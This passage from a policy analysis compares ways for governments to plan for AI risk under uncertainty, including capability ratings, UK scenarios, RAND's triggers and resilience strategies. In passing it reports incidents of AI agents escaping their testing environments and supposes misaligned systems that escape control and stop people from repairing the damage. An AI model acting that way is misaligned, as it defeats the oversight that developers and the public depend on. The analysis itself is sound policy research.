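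The team adapted its capabilities from an existing classification of AI governance work and added functions from incident response, rather than deriving them from the scenarios one at a time. Each capability pairs a function with a target. For example, "contain" paired with "deployment" means cutting off an AI system that is already in use. The team listed 65 capabilities this way and had time to rate 13 of them, each at most twice.

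For every capability and scenario, the raters wrote down their reasons and then answered five questions:

- Applicable: does the scenario create a need for this capability?
- Deployable: could a competent government improvise it in time?
- Necessary: would the response fail without it?
- Effectiveness: would its effect be negligible, partial or major?
- Externalities: would using it cost only money and effort (low), or would it do significant or severe harm?

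The answers depend on when the government acts, so raters went through each scenario step by step. They placed the capability at the first moment when it was needed, a well-meaning government would know it was needed and agree to act, and the action could still reach its target.

The team then ranked the capabilities under five rules. A capability's score is the share of scenarios in which it passes the rule's test.

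| Rule | What a capability must be in a scenario to pass |
|---|---|
| No-regret | Applicable, at least partly effective, no severe externalities |
| Decisive-only | Of major effect, no severe externalities |
| Do-no-harm | At least partly effective, low externalities |
| Load-bearing | Necessary and at least partly effective |
| Worst-case | The same as load-bearing, counting only existential scenarios |

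Mobilising institutions and acting jointly with other countries were the top-ranked capabilities under every rule except the decisive-only rule. Under that rule, containing deployed systems scored highest, at 0.32, and mobilising institutions scored just 0.04. With 28 scenarios, those scores would correspond to nine scenarios and one.

### Why most of the rules agreed

If the agreement among the rules holds up, a government could start work before deciding how cautious to be. But four of the five rules use the same test, whether a capability is at least partly effective. The fifth changes that test and is the only one that gives a different order. The rules also overlap, since every scenario that counts under do-no-harm counts under no-regret.

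Each of the pilot's rules is also a form of satisficing, because it counts the scenarios in which a capability is good enough. Their agreement is therefore not evidence that planners would choose the same capabilities whether they minimised expected harm or maximum regret.

The name "no-regret" is also too strong for the rule, because a capability that helps in 20 of 28 scenarios and does severe harm in three others would still score 0.71.

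All five rules rely on the same scenario library, so comparing their rankings can't reveal a problem with the library. Suppose one capability helps in six of eight cyber scenarios and two of eight in each of the other three classes, for a total of 12 out of 32. Another helps in one cyber scenario and four in each of the other classes, for a total of 13, so it ranks higher. If the team had collected twice as many cyber scenarios of the same kind, the first capability would rank higher, with 18 out of 40 to the second's 14.

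Mengesha and colleagues call equal weighting "a stance and not neutrality", because the mix of scenarios in the library determines how much each kind of danger counts. They add that a different team would have drawn up a different set of scenarios. They also treat their specific ranking as tentative because it rests on so few ratings.

Their library leans towards rapid progress. Its compatibility with "Slow Burn", the slowest of the UK government's five pictures of 2030, was only 14%. A planner who is confident in M1, the running example's model of gradual progress and mostly obedient systems, would consider much of the library irrelevant. The method avoids stating a probability for rapid progress, but its results still depend on how many scenarios assume rapid progress.

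The pilot also found that some loss-of-control scenarios required as many as 12 of the 13 capabilities, with no substitutes, which makes any ranking of single capabilities hard to use. A government that could afford only the top six might get almost no benefit from them. The scores don't reflect this because raters assumed that whatever takes over from a capability is already in place. The scores also don't separate cheap capabilities from expensive ones, since the lowest level of externalities covers financial costs of any size.

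The results on improvisation may be more useful. The gap between what the scenarios called for and what a government could improvise was 62% for loss of control and 57% for power concentration, compared with 38% for biology and 36% for cyberattacks, where existing institutions could handle more of the response. These figures again come from 13 capabilities, and they rank the scenarios only by how unprepared a government would be if a crisis came. But they help with timing, because a government has to build in advance whatever it can't improvise.

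The team's first recommendations take little enough effort that a government can follow them without a precise ranking. It should decide now which institution would lead in each kind of crisis, and check its contacts with AI developers, suppliers and foreign regulators. In the 2007–08 financial crisis, the WannaCry ransomware attack and the COVID-19 pandemic, officials built these contacts only after the crisis had begun.

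### The UK's scenarios and its risk register

The five pictures of 2030 come from the Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026), which updates a set from 2023. The office identified six uncertainties: AI capability, who has access to it, security, adoption, the displacement of workers, and cooperation between countries. Combining them in different ways produced these scenarios:

| Scenario | AI progress by 2030 | What else happens |
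|---|---|---|
| Slow Burn | Slows | Limited adoption; security measures contain most harms |
| Open Frontier | Slows | Wide adoption; security measures struggle |
| Augmented Growth | Continues | Mostly secure systems; labour markets adapt |
| Transformation Economy | Continues | Widespread job losses; profits go overseas |
| Take-Off | Accelerates rapidly | Misaligned systems pose severe risks; safety has low priority |

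Such a list depends on a lot of selection. The original method, in 2023, started with five uncertainties, each with two extremes, which gave 32 combinations. The office removed those that seemed incoherent, leaving 13, and experts voted for the five they found most diverse and informative.

The office declines to say how likely each scenario is. Departments are supposed to ask how a policy would perform in each one and how they might adapt it. The scenarios leave out any new action by the UK government, so that departments can add their own policies and see what changes.

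This is a sensible way to find a plan's weaknesses, but the set omits a future in which progress is rapid and the systems are obedient. The only scenario with rapid acceleration also has weak security, just as M2 combines rapid progress with weak control. A department that tests a policy against all five will therefore not learn how it performs in the missing case. The office says the real future will mix elements of several scenarios, so a department could build this case itself, but only if it noticed the omission.

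The national risk register, by contrast, requires a likelihood for the reasonable worst case of every risk. Assessors can use records of past floods to help decide what is reasonable for a flood, but for AI the decision depends on a world model. Under M1, a reasonable worst case for loss of control might be a system that causes £10 billion of damage before engineers stop it. An assessor who takes M2 seriously might choose one that causes £1 trillion.

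If the first has a 5% chance and the second a 0.1% chance, the second has twice the expected damage but falls in the register's lowest likelihood band. The assessor's choice between them could therefore move loss of control from one corner of the matrix to another, even if nobody's beliefs about AI have changed.

According to Mengesha and colleagues, the assessment behind the register leaves out emerging risks more than two years away and those with an annual likelihood below 1 in 100,000. They cite works from 2018 and 2021 for these limits, which may have changed since. The likelihood limit alone would probably not exclude AI. Even the superforecasters in the 2022 tournament gave a 0.38% chance of extinction from AI by 2100, which is about 1 in 20,000 a year if spread evenly, or five times the limit. The two-year limit matters more, because most of that risk could lie beyond it.

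The register also treats AI as a chronic risk, a long-term pressure that makes other problems worse, rather than a possible sudden emergency. This suits job losses or a slow decline in trust better than an AI system that escapes control over a weekend. The government's separate AI risk register does include loss of control. The government also reviews its general ability to respond to emergencies, and the 2026 review covered 23 capabilities. Mengesha and colleagues see this review as the only way the UK could currently prepare for a sudden AI crisis, but no department is responsible for deciding which AI capabilities it should cover.

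### RAND's advice and its triggers

Military planners prepare for a war over Taiwan without first agreeing on how likely it is. Sarma and colleagues recommend that governments prepare in the same way for artificial general intelligence (AGI), by which they mean AI that can do most economically valuable work at least as well as people. In their view, governments should pick scenarios that are plausible, consequential and demanding, especially those they have prepared for least, and work out how they would respond.

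A common argument for preparing early is that being unprepared does more harm than preparing too soon. A government without plans could face dangerous systems with no safeguards if AGI arrives in the early 2030s, whereas one that prepares for an AGI that doesn't arrive until 2050 has merely trained experts and built testing facilities early. Sarma and colleagues think this argument can justify almost any precaution if taken far enough. Badly designed rules can protect large companies from competitors and discourage research, and nobody can count the inventions they prevent.

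One proposal separates policies that are useful on any timeline, such as technical expertise in government, from those that make sense only on some timelines, such as strict safety requirements in the near term. It also matches each policy to a type of evidence. Security measures should respond to what AI systems have been shown to be capable of, even before the systems are released. Help for displaced workers can wait for signs of displacement, as long as the programmes are ready.

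This advice reduces but does not remove the need for exact probabilities. Calling a scenario "plausible" is itself a rough judgement of probability, and a planner with two plausible scenarios and money to prepare for only one still has to choose. Sarma and colleagues observe that planning for harder cases often yields tools that also work in easier ones. The running example shows a limit to this, since action b, which halves loss of control, is the best of the three actions under M2 but the worst under M1.

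They propose two examples of triggers for reassessment. If either occurs, planners should revise the assumptions behind their longer timelines:

1. AI systems show that they can complete software projects of several weeks without help.
2. AI systems substantially automate more than 50% of AI research.

The first trigger has probably been met or nearly met, at least for well-specified work. The Government Office for Science cites METR's estimate that by February 2026 the best AI models could complete software tasks of about 12 hours. At the recent doubling time of about 3.5 months, this would reach 80 hours, or two working weeks, in about December 2026. But METR's measure requires success only half the time, and the office warns that it doesn't imply models can work as independently in other kinds of work. A planner who requires reliable work on messy projects could reasonably say that the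 trigger has not been met.

Whether the second trigger has been met depends on what counts as research. If people do their remaining work at the old pace, AI can more than double the overall speed only by taking over more than half of the work. So if "research" means the labour that goes into it, and Cotra's rough estimate of a tenfold speed-up in researchers' work at Anthropic is right, at least one company has passed the threshold. But *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, 2026) reports that when AI agents had to carry out open-ended research, expert reviewers unambiguously rejected the resulting papers. If "research" means taking a vague question all the way to a sound result, this evidence suggests that the threshold is still some way off.

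Sarma and colleagues anticipated such disputes. They advise against letting indicators set off an automatic response, because AI had already passed many remarkable milestones without much change in policy, and people argue about what each one means. This advice is realistic, but it weakens the triggers. The planner who wrote down in advance that she would switch to action b after three warning signs had less room to explain the signs away. A compromise would be to fix the measurement and the review date in advance and leave the response open.

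Both triggers concern the pace of progress, so a planner needs other evidence about control. *How can policymakers manage AI risks under uncertainty?* (Régis, Tiedrich and Bérubé, 2026) mentions incidents in which AI agents from several leading developers escaped their testing environments. Incidents like these may provide some of that evidence.

Some heads of AI companies expect human-level AI between 2026 and 2029. Sarma and colleagues accept that if these forecasts are right, many of their proposed preparations would come too late. They conclude that governments should begin at once with the preparations that can be finished quickly.

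### The case for resilience

Narayanan and Kapoor argued in 2024 that probabilities of AI catastrophe are too unreliable for policy. A year later, in *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, they proposed that governments concentrate instead on resilience, a society's capacity to deal with harm. Resilience includes advance measures that make a shock less likely to cause harm and make any harm less severe.

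They prefer policies that remain helpful, or at least harmless, if the assumptions behind them turn out to be wrong. They sort resilience measures into four groups:

- protecting the foundations of democracy, such as a free press;
- building the capacity to respond, for example through technical expertise in government and transparency from AI developers;
- direct defences that help whatever happens, such as early warning systems, protection for whistleblowers and AI tools for people who defend computer networks;
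- measures that spread power over AI, such as releasing AI models openly and having several regulators instead of one.

The main rival in their account is nonproliferation, which tries to keep powerful AI in few hands through licences, export controls or bans on open release. They consider it brittle because the knowledge needed to build AI is widespread and costs keep falling. The barrier will eventually fail, and a society that relied on it will have few other defences. Concentration is also dangerous because a flaw in one dominant AI model would affect every product built on it. Similarly, computer worms spread easily in the 2000s because so many machines ran Microsoft Windows.

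Their later essay, the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, gives examples of resilience. Software companies defeated those worms by paying people to report flaws, testing programs automatically and distributing repairs faster, not by restricting access to the internet. Governments can guard against biological attacks by screening orders for synthetic DNA and tracking dangerous materials, which helps whether or not the attacker used AI.

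The same essay concedes that attackers don't have to wait for organisations to adopt AI, which is a slow process. It also concedes that schools, hospitals and power grids are at real risk, and that restricting access to the most advanced systems may help for a short time. Finally, it acknowledges that governments have done little to build resilience so far, because this requires many agencies to cooperate, whereas a government can order a few companies to act with a single decision.

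By November 2026, Kapoor and colleagues expected AI capabilities to keep improving quickly and took seriously the possibility that AI will automate AI research. They still thought the speed of human and organisational change would limit how fast AI transforms society. They treated alignment as one defence among several and called resilience "the most neglected component". The case for resilience therefore doesn't require slow progress in AI itself.

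Régis and colleagues give similar advice in a guide for policymakers, but they start from the difficulty of estimating the likelihood and severity of AI risks. They recommend reducing vulnerabilities, limiting how far harm spreads and keeping the ability to adapt.

In the running example, the first three groups of measures resemble action r, which cuts every scenario by a fifth. But Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that the fourth might make a superintelligent AI system harder to control. Suppose that spreading access cuts misuse and concentration of power by a quarter each but raises loss of control by a quarter. The total risk then falls from 8% to 6.5% under M1 and rises from 25% to 28.75% under M2, so spreading access lowers the expected total risk only if M1 has a probability above about 0.71.

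Such a measure fails their own standard of robustness because it does harm if a key assumption is wrong. They recommend pursuing the fourth group cautiously while preparing to change course. But nobody can recall an AI model once people around the world have downloaded it, so open release is one of the hardest measures to reverse.

### Fast or irreversible harm

Resilience depends on having time to respond and something left to recover. If the number of computers damaged by an attack doubles every day, a response that takes ten days to organise will face about a thousand times as much damage as an immediate one. Some harms also destroy the means of recovery. A regime that nobody can remove would control the courts and press meant to correct it, and AI systems that had escaped control might stop people from repairing the damage.

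Suppose for these reasons that resilience cuts misuse and concentration of power by a fifth but does nothing about loss of control. It would then be a good policy under M1, which its supporters expect to be right, leaving a risk of 6.6%, almost as low as with r. It would be a weak policy under M2, which their critics fear is right, leaving a risk of 24%, compared with 20% for r and 15% for b.

Supporters can answer that many of their measures work before any harm occurs. For example, screening DNA orders can stop an attack no matter how fast the disease would have spread. They can also argue that the alternative, restricting AI, is no better, because they estimate that publicly available AI is at most a few months behind the most advanced systems. If restrictions can delay dangerous capabilities by only that long, a government will need its defences soon anyway.

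These answers are strongest for misuse, where an attacker needs materials, equipment and targets that a society can protect. They are weaker for loss of control, because it is harder to predict what a very capable AI system would need. The disagreement is then about the forecast again. The writer Derek Thompson finds that the evidence on jobs and growth fits the view of AI as a normal technology, then asks what follows if that view is wrong. The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* rejects several of that view's premises, including slow adoption, strict limits on the speed of AI progress, and the idea that control without alignment is enough. Someone who agrees with that criticism will want protection against M2 in particular, and general resilience may provide little of it.

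A government that chooses resilience also has to decide what to protect. Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky (2026), in *Load-Bearing*, choose critical infrastructure, where they think AI adoption is outpacing safeguards. But money spent on power grids can't be spent on disease surveillance or independent courts. Choosing among these still requires ranking the scenarios, because grids matter most if the main danger is attack or accident, and courts matter most if it is concentration of power.

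The second ranking may still be easier to agree on. A power grid could fail because of criminals, a war, a faulty AI system or one that resists control, and a stronger grid would help in all four cases. People who disagree about which is most likely could therefore support the same investment. A larger version of the capability pilot could help to show whether many targets are like this.

### The missing simulation study

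In 2022 and 2023, advocates of methods for deep uncertainty proposed planning AI governance with Robust Decision Making, which tests plans against many simulated futures. One proposal would start with an agent-based model, which simulates companies, governments and users that each follow their own rules and react to one another. A computer would then search for policies that do well by several measures, and analysts would look for the conditions in which those policies fail. The proposal gave existential risk as an example but only sketched it roughly.

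As of December 2026, nobody appears to have published a completed study of this kind. Mengesha and colleagues wrote that planning across many futures "has yet to be applied seriously to AI". Their pilot draws on the principles of Robust Decision Making but uses ratings instead of simulation. Ratings can record that a capability would help in a given scenario, but not how a policy would change the course of events. For example, a safety programme might make AI systems more useful and so speed up their development.

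A simulation could represent such effects, but its builders would need rules for how much AI speeds up AI research, how companies respond to rivals, and how often control methods fail. Experts disagree about all three. Analysts could run rival versions, but many might match the past equally well, as in Robalino and Lempert's climate study. The record for AI is much shorter and would probably rule out even fewer. Such a study would do little to settle when rapid progress will come, but it could show which combinations of assumptions make a particular policy fail, and whether any of those combinations is missing from the scenarios that governments now use.

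Two smaller projects would not need a simulation. The full matrix of 65 capabilities and 28 scenarios has 1,820 pairs, and the pilot covered at most 364. A larger panel could rate the rest, although this would take thousands of judgements. A second team could build its own scenario library from different questions and rate the same 13 capabilities against it. If mobilising institutions and joint international action came top again, the result would depend much less on one team's choice of scenarios.
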